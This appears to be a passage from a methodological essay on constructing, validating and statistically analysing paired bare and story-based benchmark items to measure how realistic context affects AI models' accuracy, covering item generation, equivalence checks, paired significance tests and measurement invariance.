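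The choice of context depends on the claim being tested. A minimal context is better for testing whether the setting itself matters, and a rich one for testing whether a model can handle the kind of message a depot manager would send. Designers should write both if they can, along with a third version that pads the minimal story with irrelevant text to the length of the rich one. If a model does well on the padded version but badly on the rich one, length is probably not the reason.

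### Language models as item writers

Language models now draft many of these items. In *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, Wu and Ismaili (2026) had a system built on OpenAI's models write 19 new versions of each of 13 multiple-choice questions. They judged 89% of the 247 results usable without changes. The new question tested the same physics in 95% of cases, but the wrong options kept their original logic in only 59%. Wrong options often reflect typical mistakes, and a question becomes easier if they no longer tempt anyone.

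The system did worst at inventing new scenarios, which a pair requires. When the original question had an abstract setting, such as an object whose displacement follows a given function, the system was supposed to invent a new scenario but did so in only 5% of cases, and otherwise just changed the numbers. It also did poorly in a preliminary test on problems with a rich story, where it mostly swapped the objects and kept the scenario. Thirteen questions from one course are a small sample, and a prompt that explicitly demanded a realistic setting would probably do better, as Cao and colleagues' did.

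More detailed instructions seem to help. Liu and colleagues divide the work among several prompts, with separate rules for a problem's structure and setting. For a problem about dragging an object, one prompt produces scenes such as a horse pulling a sledge over snow. The next chooses a plausible weight and angle for that scene, and a short program calculates the force. This division prevents many arithmetic errors, but it did not prevent the mistake about the boat, which came from what the scene implied. In another of their problems, a stunt performer falls 15 metres onto a mat, and students had to ask during the exam whether the height was measured from the ground or from the compressed mat.

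With little human editing, the results can be much worse. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues tried out fourth-grade questions that language models had written in Polish in 2024, correcting only minor errors. Some questions had no correct answer and others had several. Today's models are much stronger, so these failures are probably less common now.

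Repetition may be harder to remove. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) proposes using language models to detect scenarios and phrasings that recur across a large item collection. If half the stories in a set of pairs are about drones, part of the context effect may be specific to drones. One remedy is to write several stories for each task, as Cao and colleagues did for the 2024 competition problems with two additional sets of stories.

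Another problem with using language models to check the drafts is that they may all make the same mistakes. Hao and colleagues accepted a rewritten proof problem only after five judges had approved it unanimously twice in a row. They calculate that a flawed problem has less than a one in ten billion chance of getting through, assuming that the judges make mistakes independently. But all five were copies of the same model, o3. If o3 tends to overlook that a crate cannot be split between two vans, all five copies may well overlook it. Hao and colleagues also had people check a tenth of the accepted problems, which is better protection against mistakes the judges share.

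## Checking that the two versions are equivalent

The two versions of a pair can have the same structure but differ in difficulty. Careful readers can check from the text whether the structure is the same, meaning that the same steps lead to the same answer. To check whether the difficulty is the same, meaning that the same respondents are as likely to answer one version correctly as the other, researchers have to give the items to respondents.

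How closely the two versions must match in structure is partly a matter of choice. Simon and Hayes called two problems isomorphic only if each successive situation in one corresponds to a single situation in the other. Wu and Ismaili consider this standard unrealistic for physics, where people solve the same problem in different ways, and note that researchers now tend to require only the same core concepts. A workable rule for AI benchmarks, between these two standards, is that any valid method for one version should also work on the other, and neither version should require knowledge that the other does not.

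Even problems with exactly the same structure can differ greatly in difficulty, as the Tower of Hanoi puzzles show. A solver has to find the right steps before carrying them out, and the wording can make that easy or hard. Difficulty also depends on the solver. Wu and Ismaili point out that novices' use of physics knowledge depends heavily on surface features, so two problems that look the same to an expert may not look the same to a beginner.

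### How often matched items turn out equally hard

Bejar and colleagues got encouraging results with their item models for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE). They randomly gave 277 people one of three test forms, each with different items from the same 20 item models. Item difficulties on any two forms correlated between 0.80 and 0.88, and the forms' average difficulties differed by at most 0.13 logits. People spent similar amounts of time on items from the same model. *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* also reports very similar difficulties for variants of the GRE's antonym and analogy questions.

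Contextual pairs will probably match less closely in difficulty. An item model like the one about map distances changes the numbers and units but not the whole setting, and test developers had already rejected models whose items seemed to vary a lot in difficulty. Only about 90 people answered each item, too few to detect a moderate difference in difficulty between two items.

Other templates did much worse. In *An Evaluation of Automatic Item Generation* (2022), Hwanggyu Lim, Jaehwa Choi and their co-authors pilot-tested three items from each of 23 templates for a large-scale assessment. Nine templates produced equivalent items, five needed minor revisions, and nine needed major changes.

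Versions of the same medical question can also differ widely in difficulty. Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, made four versions of each of 50 exam questions by changing details such as a patient's age or symptoms, and put them into four exam papers. Each of 2,218 final-year students at 12 UK medical schools took one paper. After the researchers removed four faulty questions, the average share of correct answers ranged from 55% to 65% across the papers. For 21 of the remaining 46 questions, the share of correct answers differed by at least 15 percentage points between the easiest and hardest versions.

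In a question about kidney stones, between 30% and 60% of students chose the right investigation, depending on the version. They seemed to do better when the question described the pain as going from "loin to groin", the textbook phrase. Expert panels had estimated what percentage of barely competent students would answer each version correctly, and their estimates ranged only from 52% to 60%. Experts may therefore be poor judges of how much a change in wording affects less experienced people.

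The researchers assigned papers to whole schools rather than individual students, and the papers had no questions in common. Some schools' students may have been stronger or further along in their exam preparation. A 10-point overall difference between groups could account for much of a 15-point gap on a single question, but not most of a 30-point gap.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 sets of their AI-drafted physics problems on students and found no significant differences in difficulty within 15 of them. But each problem received only 5 to 20 answers, so the test could easily have missed sizeable differences. The share of correct answers varied between problems in the same set, with an average standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With ten answers per problem, chance alone would produce about 14 points.

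The study by Sonnleitner and colleagues is the closest to isomorphic pairs, because it compared some bare items with contextual ones. It covered 35,058 pupils in Luxembourg. The setting significantly affected difficulty in 6 of 7 number and arithmetic templates in Grade 1, 7 of 8 in Grade 3 and 2 of 8 in Grade 5. Usually one setting was easier or harder than the rest. Bare and contextual items could be compared in seven of these templates, and they differed significantly in three.

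Whether a difference between these success rates is statistically significant depends heavily on sample size. With hundreds of pupils per item, as in Luxembourg, even a small difference can be significant, while with ten answers per item a large one may not be. So the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two items are equally hard.

### Measuring the spread within a family

It is more informative to measure how much the items in a family differ. In a model that Glas and van der Linden published in 2003, each item has its own random deviation from the family's average:

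difficulty of an item = family mean + deviation

The radicals determine a family's mean difficulty, and the incidentals, or surface features, cause individual items to deviate from it. These deviations average zero, and their variance measures how much the surface features affect difficulty. If the variance is zero, all the items in the family are equally hard. If it is small and the family mean is known, developers can use new items without trying out each one first.

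Suppose an AI model has a 70% chance of answering the average item in a family correctly, which is a log-odds of 0.85. If item difficulty within the family has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, an item one standard deviation harder than average lowers the log-odds to 0.35 and the chance of a correct answer to 59%. The table gives the same calculation for other standard deviations.

| Standard deviation within the family | Item one standard deviation harder | Average item | Item one standard deviation easier |
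|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 logits | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| 0.5 logits | 59% | 70% | 79% |
| 1 logit | 46% | 70% | 86% |

This spread can easily look like a context effect. If each version of a pair has its own deviation with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the gap between the versions has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 logits. A model with a 70% chance of solving the bare version might well have only a 53% chance of solving the contextual one, even if realistic settings make no difference on average. Over 50 pairs, the standard deviation of the average gap shrinks to 0.1 logits. Writing several stories for each task also helps, because researchers can then check whether the bare version differs from the stories more than the stories differ from each other.

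Several later methods focus on the variance. In *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models*, Sinharay and Johnson (2005) describe rough and rigorous ways to measure how close a template's items are to being isomorphic. The model in *A Framework for the Pre-Calibration of Automatically Generated Items* has mean and variance parameters for judging the quality of the generation process.

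Ignoring the variance does little harm when the aim is only to score people. In simulations by Bejar and colleagues, variation within families made scores less precise but did not bias them, and a slightly longer test could make up for the lost precision. Lathrop and Cheng (2016) also found in simulations, reported in *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*, that estimates of people's ability hardly suffered. However, the unmodelled variation biased other estimates in predictable ways, which affected conclusions about the items. A context effect is a difference between items, so a study of pairs cannot safely ignore this variation.

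Estimating the variance takes many items as well as many people. In *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space*, Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck (2026) treat incidentals as a random sample of all the surface details a template could produce, just as the participants are a sample of people. In their memory test, people have one minute to learn which of 20 emblems goes with which frame. The radical is how much visual detail they have to remember, and the incidentals include the pairings and the layout.

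In one data set, 208 people took the same nine items, three at each of three levels of difficulty. The average score was 11.1 out of 20 at the easiest level and 7.4 at the hardest. At the middle level, the estimated variance from incidentals was 0.4 (a standard deviation of 0.6 points), but the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 7.1. The upper end of that interval is a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which is large compared with the 3.7-point difference between the easiest and hardest levels. With only three items at a level, the variance between items can't be estimated precisely, however many people answer them.

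Jahn and colleagues then gave each of 204 other people their own set of nine newly generated items. The scores were no noisier than in the first data set, as they should have been if the incidentals made some items much harder than others. At the middle level, the noise variance was 6.3, compared with 6.5 before. Given the uncertainty in this comparison, the incidental variance could be only as high as about 0.9.

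Researchers can use both designs with AI models. Giving every model the same pairs makes the models easy to compare, and generating new pairs for each run tests whether the results hold for the template as a whole.

### A checking procedure for AI items

Gierl and Lai note that generated items still need a trial with test-takers to find out how difficult they are. AI pairs need one too, but it makes sense to check their structure first, which is cheaper. The full procedure has four steps:

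1. Experts solve each version without seeing its partner or the expected answer, and no expert gets both versions of the same pair. An expert who gets the faulty story about vans and crates will answer 12 instead of 15, which exposes the hidden constraint.
2. Someone else reads only the contextual version and writes down the bare task, and the team compares it with the original. This also catches faults that step 1 would miss because they happen not to change the answer, as in the crate story when each van can carry 900 kg.
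3. Reviewers look for ambiguity by listing every answer that a reasonable reader could defend. The van problem in the first section, for example, does not state on which side of the depot the customer lives. If the road runs past the depot and the customer lives in the other direction, the van has to turn round and drive 195 km, which takes 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of 3 hours. Adding that the customer lives further along the road, ahead of the van, removes the ambiguity.
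4. A sample of people who can do this kind of task answers the items. Each person gets only one version of each pair, chosen at random.

Reviewers should read the individual items as well as the templates. Westacott and colleagues removed one question because their software had produced versions with more than one correct answer. The students' results had not revealed the fault, and the researchers noticed it only when they read each version. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* describes generators that help with part of this work by checking whether the answer key is factually correct.

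The human sample can reveal faults that reviewers missed. If people who do well on the rest of the test tend to get an item wrong, its answer key may be faulty. Muszyński and colleagues found such items among the questions that language models had written, and Westacott and colleagues used the same pattern to choose questions for review.

Before testing whether two versions are equally hard, the team should decide how large a difference it would tolerate, say 5 percentage points. It then needs enough people for the whole confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, to fall within that margin. For a single pair that people get right about 70% of the time, this takes around 650 people per version, even if the observed difference is zero. For the average of 50 pairs, 100 people in total are enough to narrow the interval to about 2.5 points either way. So a human sample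 can show that a set of pairs is balanced on average, but seldom that a particular pair is. For tasks that only specialists can do, even 100 people may be too many to recruit.

If people find the contextual versions harder, the team should look again for hidden steps. If it finds none, the pairs may still be sound, since stories also change how well people do algebra. Equivalent structure is enough to show that a setting lowers a model's accuracy on a task. But to claim that settings affect the model when they would not affect people, researchers also need evidence that people find the two versions about equally hard. They should specify which people this evidence covers, because the Luxembourg results suggest that settings matter less to older pupils.

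### Language models as checkers

Language models can do some of this checking with little effort. Liu and colleagues had 17 open models solve their physics problems in place of students. For 13 sets of problems, they could compare the results with those of real students. The students' results showed uneven difficulty in three sets, and the models' results showed it in two of those three and in two others. Because there were so few student answers per problem, it is unclear whether the two extra sets were false alarms.

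The models were less reliable at ranking individual problems by difficulty. Within a set, the correlation between the models' accuracy and the students' ranged from −0.37 to 0.54. The smallest models failed too many problems to be informative and the larger ones solved too many, so Liu and colleagues recommend choosing models about as good as the students. Today's strongest models would probably solve nearly every version of such problems, so their scores couldn't be used to tell which versions are harder.

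A model's written solution may be more useful than its score. In one problem, a ball rolls into a 2-metre patch of mud and hits an elastic band when "nearing the middle" of the patch. One model assumed the ball had crossed all 2 metres before reaching the band, instead of about 1 metre. Students also did badly on this problem. Reviewers can use an error like this to find the phrase that causes the trouble and decide whether to reword it.

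Liu and colleagues used these models to solve problems, which is a different task from judging whether two versions are equivalent. A model used as a judge may miss the same things as the models under test. If it approves the faulty crate story, models that make the same mistake will be marked correct.

A judge may also reject stories that people find clear but it cannot follow. Similar models would probably fail those stories too, so removing them makes the context effect look smaller than it is. Using a judge from another developer reduces these risks, but models from different developers may still make some of the same mistakes.

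It is therefore safer to use a language model to flag possible faults than to approve pairs. People can check each flagged fault, and also check a random sample of the unflagged pairs to estimate how many faults the model misses.

### Repairs after a model has failed

If developers check for mistakes only in the items a model got wrong, they can make a context effect appear where there is none.

Suppose a model scores 80% on each version of 100 item pairs. It solves both versions of 70 pairs, neither version of 10, and only one version of the other 20, which are called discordant pairs. In 10 of these it solves the bare version, and in the other 10 the contextual one. The developers then reread the contextual versions of the 10 pairs where the model solved only the bare version, decide that five are ambiguous, and drop those pairs. On the remaining 95 pairs, the model scores 79% (75/95) on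 the bare versions and 84% (80/95) on the contextual ones, so realistic settings now seem to help by 5 points.

The five stories may have been ambiguous, but nobody reread the bare versions the model had failed or the stories it had solved, which may be just as ambiguous. Rewriting the failed stories until the model solves them causes a similar problem.

The bias can also go the other way. Developers who want a difficult benchmark may drop or rewrite the stories that a model solves, which makes the context effect look too large. These changes also disadvantage that model relative to others, because some of the remaining failures are peculiar to it or due to chance.

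The simplest protection is to finish all the checks and fix the set of pairs before running any model whose results will be published. Benchmark developers who want to try the items on a model first can use one whose results they won't publish, preferably from a different model developer. If a mistake turns up later, reviewers should reread both the bare and contextual versions, including those the models solved, without knowing the results. The benchmark developers should then publish the scores from before and after the corrections.

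## Running the pairs and estimating the effect of context

After checking and fixing the pairs, the team can run them on the AI models it wants to study. A model that starts every item in a new session can't carry a solution from one version to the other, the way some of the physics students did, so it can take both versions as often as the budget allows. People can't do this because they can't completely forget what they thought the first time, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

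The team loses the advantage if anything carries over between sessions, so the two versions should never appear in the same conversation, and the team should switch off any feature that stores earlier conversations.

### Giving both versions under the same conditions

Everything except the text of the item should be the same for both versions: the model version, the instructions, the tools, the amount of reasoning allowed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A shared limit on output length can still affect the versions unequally. If a story leads the model to write a longer solution, the model may hit the limit before answering, and the marking program will count that as a mistake. It is best to set the limit high and report how often responses to each version reached it.

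Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's answers repeatable. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. They cite a study in which such differences alone shifted the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. If a team ran all the bare items on Monday and all the contextual ones on Friday, a change in the provider's servers could look like a context effect. Running the two versions in random order avoids this.

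The scoring rule matters even more. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) rescored the same model outputs with a different rule for extracting the final answer. One model's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Pairs are especially prone to this kind of error because a model may answer the equation with "t = 3" and the van problem with "three hours after 9:00". A program that takes the last number in the text would mark the second answer wrong. Both versions should therefore ask for the answer in the same form, and someone should read a sample of the marked answers from each.

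Before comparing the versions, it helps to know how much a model's results vary between runs of the same items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference must be zero. For pairs, this means running the bare items twice and treating the second run as the contextual one. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each item, the two runs will differ on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the items. A similar share of discordant pairs in the real comparison would not be evidence that context matters.

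### Rival causes of a gap

Even when the team runs both versions of an item under identical conditions, a gap between their scores can have several explanations, because the contextual version usually differs from its partner in more than its setting. For each additional difference, the team can write a control version that changes only that feature, or remove the difference altogether.

| Rival cause | Control | Example for 45t + 30 = 165 |
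|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised the published item | Fresh bare item | Solve for t: 35t + 40 = 180. |
| The contextual version is longer | Bare item with neutral padding | A few sentences about the history of the equals sign, followed by the equation |
| The contextual version uses words instead of symbols | Paraphrase without a setting | A number times 45, plus 30, makes 165. What is the number? |
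| The versions call for different kinds of answer | Shared answer format | Both versions end: "Write only the number on the last line." |

If the padded equation lowers a model's score as much as the van story does, the drop is probably due to length. The padding should contain no numbers and nothing that resembles a condition of the problem, or it will also test whether the model can ignore distractions. The paraphrase serves the same purpose for AI models as Koedinger and Nathan's version without a waiter did for students. As with the stories, writing several paraphrases helps show how much the score varies with wording alone.

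Even when both versions of an item share an answer format, the size of the gap between them may depend on which format that is. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, studied eight models that did worse on altered versions of arithmetic problems. When they changed the layout of the worked solutions in the prompt, the drop was no longer statistically significant for five of the eight under any of the four new layouts. One of the five, Llama 3 8B, often returned an empty answer under some of the new layouts. Running the pairs in two formats would show whether a gap comes from the setting or appears only with one format.

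Memorisation is the hardest of these causes to control, because a fresh item has to be as hard as the old one, and a new exam doesn't guarantee that. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model solved 58.5% of competition problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. The model solved every 2025 problem on which its reasoning reached a conclusion, and the paper attributes the lower score to harder or less familiar problems. Memorisation could also explain the gap, since a model may finish sooner on a problem it has seen before. Putting new numbers in the same template gives a closer match than using a new exam.

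### The four-cell design

To separate memorisation from context, the team needs a fresh contextual item as well as a fresh bare one. Each template then supplies four items: the published problem and a fresh one with new numbers, each in a bare and a contextual version. Suppose a model scores as follows:

| | Bare | In context | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problem | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
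| Fresh problem | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

The bottom row suggests that the context effect is closer to 3 points than to the 12 points we would get from the top row alone. Most of the 12-point gap probably arose because the model had seen the bare published problems before. Rewriting a problem as a story hides the familiar wording, so the model loses the benefit of having memorised it.

The difference between the two gaps, here 9 points, is less certain than either gap alone. If each gap has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2.8 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. A difference of 9 points would then be distinguishable from zero, but a difference of 5 would not.

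Memorisation can also affect the contextual version of a published problem, because it has the same numbers and answer as the original. A model that recognises the original problem may score higher on the contextual version than it otherwise would, which would make the context effect in the top row too small.

### What changing the numbers has shown

Earlier work has used the left-hand column of this design. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Nearly all of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, which the researchers took as evidence that language models do not really reason.

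The researchers' significance test compared the scores on the 50 sets of variants with the score on the 100 original questions, as if that score were exact. For a model that gets 80% of 100 questions right, the score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Critics proposed a test that accounts for this error, but the researchers replied that extensive testing would add little to their main point.

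Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models with a method that accounts for which template each question came from. Only eight showed a significant change, even before any correction for the number of models tested. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. After they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight.

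This weakens the original conclusion, but it does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of several points could easily have gone undetected. The 20 models were also small and are now old.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence of memorisation in *MATH-Perturb*. They altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems split into a training set and a test set. If memorisation inflates scores, changing the numbers should lower scores more on problems from the training set, and for some models it did.

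| Model | Training part, original → altered | Testing part, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1% → 35.4% | 24.4% → 26.1% |
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3% → 7.3% | 5.2% → 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.7% → 87.8% | 92.2% → 95.7% |

Other models did not fit the pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, lost 7 points on the testing part, but that is only eight problems out of 115.

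Huang and colleagues also wrote a harder set, in which a small edit makes the original method useless. The model o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% with the simple changes and 78.5% on the hard ones. The hard problems need a new method, so they are not isomorphic to the originals, and the drop in score is not evidence about context or memorised answers in the sense used here. Some of the mistakes are still informative. In one original problem, the probability that three people picked from a round table of ten sit next to each other is 1/12. The hard version adds a condition about the order in which they speak, which lowers the answer to 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes produced an argument for 1/12.

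Newer models seem less sensitive to such changes. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) alters problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Many of these alterations scramble the text, which would not happen in a realistic setting. The models did relatively well when words were substituted, which is the kind of change closest to a new story.

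### Estimating the effect from paired results

Suppose a team gives a model 200 pairs, once each, with these results:

| | Solved in context | Not solved in context |
|---|---|---|
| Solved bare | 138 | 22 |
| Not solved bare | 10 | 30 |

The model solves 160 bare items (80%) and 148 contextual ones (74%). The 168 pairs on which the two results agree do not affect the gap, which comes entirely from the 32 discordant pairs. If n is the number of pairs, b the number solved only bare and c the number solved only in context, then:

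effect = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The second formula comes from scoring each pair 1 if the model solved only the bare version, −1 if it solved only the contextual one, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the effect, and their variance is (b + c)/n minus the square of the effect. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error. Kübler and colleagues use the same variance to compare two models on one set of items.

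Here the effect is 12/200, a loss of 6 percentage points. The standard error is √(32 − 0.72)/200, or 2.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points. Comparing 80% with 74% as if the items were unpaired would give a standard error of 4.2 points and an interval that includes zero.

McNemar's test checks whether the split between b and c could be due to chance. If the setting made no difference overall, each discordant pair would be equally likely to fall either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would then be 0.0501, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A common approximation, based on (b − c)² divided by b + c, gives 0.034, which is below the threshold.

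The choice of test can therefore decide whether a result counts as significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version detects real differences considerably less often than the approximation or a compromise called the mid-p test. The mid-p test gives a p-value of 0.035 here. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a real example on a public leaderboard, where two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. The team should choose its test beforehand, and readers should give little weight to whether a result like this falls above or below 0.05.

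Kotawala suggests also reporting how many items a comparison would need for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. The required number is (1.96 + 0.84)² times the variance, divided by the square of the gap. For a 6-point gap with 16% of pairs discordant, that is about 340 pairs, so 200 was fewer than needed.

If the model attempts each version several times, the team can score each pair more finely, as the share of bare attempts solved minus the share of contextual attempts solved. The estimated effect is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of pairs. For a model that solves every item 80% of the time in either version, the standard error with 200 pairs is 4 points with one attempt at each version and 1.3 points with ten.

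Wang found that in comparisons between models, chance variation in the answers is usually larger than variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging combined cut the standard error of a typical comparison from 6 points to between 1 and 2. Repetition helps only up to a point, because when a setting hurts some tasks and not others, a precise estimate of the average harm also requires more pairs.

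All of this requires keeping the results linked item by item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 results per condition but did not link them across conditions, so it had to test for equivalence on the averages of three runs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmark developers should publish the result on every item, which would let others redo an analysis like this one.

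### Showing that a setting makes little difference

Suppose the 32 discordant pairs had split 16 to 16. The observed effect would be zero, but the standard error would still be 2.8 points, so the data would be compatible with a true loss of 4 points. As in the trials with people, a non-significant gap is weak evidence of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for articles that reported "no effect" and found that most of these conclusions rested only on a non-significant result.

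To support a claim that the effect is negligible, the team declares a margin beforehand, as it did when checking the pairs on people. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a loss as large as the margin and one to reject a gain as large. In practice, it checks that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. With the 16 to 16 split, that interval runs from −4.7 to 4.7 points, so the team can rule out an effect of 5 points but not one of 3.

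The number of pairs needed for 80% power, if the true gap is zero, is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × share of discordant pairs / margin²

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error rate in each one-sided test. The 1.282 comes from splitting the 20% risk of failure between the two sides, since chance can push the result too far in either direction. With 16% of pairs discordant and a margin of 3 points, n = 8.56 × 0.16/0.0009, or about 1,520 pairs. Amogh Singh's published tables for this purpose use 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would give 1,100 pairs. But if the true gap is zero, a test of that size succeeds only about 60% of the time.

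Even 1,520 pairs may be too few. If the setting lowers the model's score by 1 point, which is well within the margin, the test needs about 2,500 pairs. Few teams will write that many by hand, so a claim that context makes no difference will usually depend on generated items, many repeated attempts or a wider margin.

A claim of equivalence can mean little if the margin is wide. *NOLLI* (2026) gave 12 models the same kinds of puzzle in Korean and English and declared the languages equivalent for all 12, within 10 points. Four of the models also showed a significant difference, of up to 4.8 points. Both findings can be true, but someone choosing a model for Korean users may well care about 4.8 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids having to choose a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data support. For the 16 to 16 split this would be 4.7 points, and readers could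 judge whether that is small enough.

An average effect near zero can also result from changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Amogh Singh compared AI models with their originals or other baselines 1,707 times. In 145 of these comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they had solved different items. Some of this difference is the ordinary inconsistency that a null test measures. But if the share of discordant pairs is well above the level in the null test, the setting may be helping on some tasks and hurting on others, and the team should check which.

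### Pairs that are not independent

The formulas so far assume that the 200 pairs are independent, which is false if they come from 20 templates with ten pairs each. A model that misreads the story about filling lorries with diesel will probably misread it whatever the numbers are, so a single misunderstanding would make it fail on all ten pairs.

If each template supplies m pairs and results within a template have a correlation of r, the variance of the estimated effect is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten pairs per template and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 200 pairs give about as much precision as 71 independent ones. The standard error in the example rises from 2.8 to 4.7 points, and the interval widens from 0.5 to 11.5 points to −3.2 to 15.2 points.

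This problem is not rare. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites work in which standard errors that accounted for repeated sampling of the same item were over three times the usual ones. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of a 12,032-question leaderboard were too small for the benchmark to resolve. The number rose to six after accounting for the questions' grouping into 14 subjects.

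A simple remedy is to resample whole templates. A computer draws 20 templates at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and calculates the effect from all their pairs. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Długosz and colleagues combine resampling with a regression for each model:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of the altered version

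The baseline allows some templates to be harder than others, and the second term estimates the change in logits, which in a study of pairs would be the effect of context. When the budget is limited, 100 templates with two pairs each are better than 20 with ten. More templates also average out accidental differences in difficulty between items within a family.

### Two ways to see an effect that isn't there

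Counting only the pairs whose bare item the model solved can make context seem harmful when it has no effect. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any item, whether bare or in context. Out of 100 pairs, it solves on average 80 of the bare items. It then solves 64 of their 80 partners in context and fails 16. Someone who counts only those 80 pairs will report that context made the model fail 20% of the problems it could solve.

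The analysis leaves out the 20 pairs whose bare item the model failed. The model solves the contextual item in 16 of those pairs, which exactly balances the 16 losses. The same error occurs in reverse if the analysis includes only pairs whose contextual item the model solved, because removing the context then appears to lower its score by 20%.

This restriction is reasonable for studying the kind of mistake a model makes. Cao and colleagues used it when they sorted errors on their story problems into types, though some of those errors must have been chance failures. To estimate how often context causes a mistake, the team should use all the pairs. If it wants only tasks the model can usually do, it can select them with one run and then do new runs of both versions. In the example, the model would then solve 80% of the selected items in each version, and the false effect would disappear.

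Results from very small sets of items can also mislead. Cao and colleagues turned 30 competition problems from 2024 into stories and ran GPT-5 once on each version. It solved 27 of the originals and 25 of the stories. If it lost two problems in the story version and gained none, two flips of a fair coin would give a split that uneven half the time. If it lost more than two and gained others, the evidence for a real drop is weaker still. The result is compatible with both no loss and a loss of 15 percentage points, so it tells us little about GPT-5. A fall across many models would be better evidence that the stories are harder, but it would still rest on the same 30 problems.

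### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Strong models now solve nearly all items in many benchmarks, which makes a context effect hard to measure. A setting that adds one logit of difficulty lowers a model's accuracy only from 99% to 97%, which is about three or four more mistakes over 200 pairs.

Near the ceiling, faulty items may also account for most of the mistakes. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, note that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. In one comparison, correcting the questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score to second place. A model that scores 95% on such a benchmark may have solved every valid question. If a writer happens to fix a faulty question while turning it into a story, the setting will seem to have helped the model. Harder tasks are the best remedy, as long as the model can still solve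 a good share of the bare versions.

The scale matters at the bottom of the range as well. The tables by Cao and colleagues give relative drops, while the averages in their summary are in percentage points, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. On the same 30 problems:

| Model | Bare | In context | Drop in points | Relative drop | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 6.7 | 7% | 0.6 |
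| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 3.3 | 50% | 0.7 |

GPT-4o mini's relative drop was about seven times as large as GPT-5's, even though it lost one problem and GPT-5 lost two. Logits are the fairest of the three scales for comparing models of such different ability, but the counts are too small to show on any scale which model the stories affected more.

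## Testing whether both versions measure the same ability

If a setting helps some models and hurts others, as happened with the working children and school pupils in Delhi, the two versions measure partly different abilities. Psychometricians check for this by testing measurement invariance, which holds when scores relate to the ability being measured in the same way across groups or conditions.

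### Structure, loadings and intercepts

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

F(score | ability, group) = F(score | ability)

Here F is the distribution of scores, which must be the same in every group for respondents of equal ability. In a study of item pairs, the bare and contextual versions replace the groups.

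Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, starting from an equation for the expected score:

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

The loading is the amount by which the score rises with each unit of ability, and the intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero. Each step adds a requirement:

1. **Same structure.** The same abilities explain the scores in both conditions. This fails if the equations depend only on algebra but the van problems depend on algebra and reading.
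2. **Same loadings.** An extra unit of ability raises the score by the same amount in both conditions.
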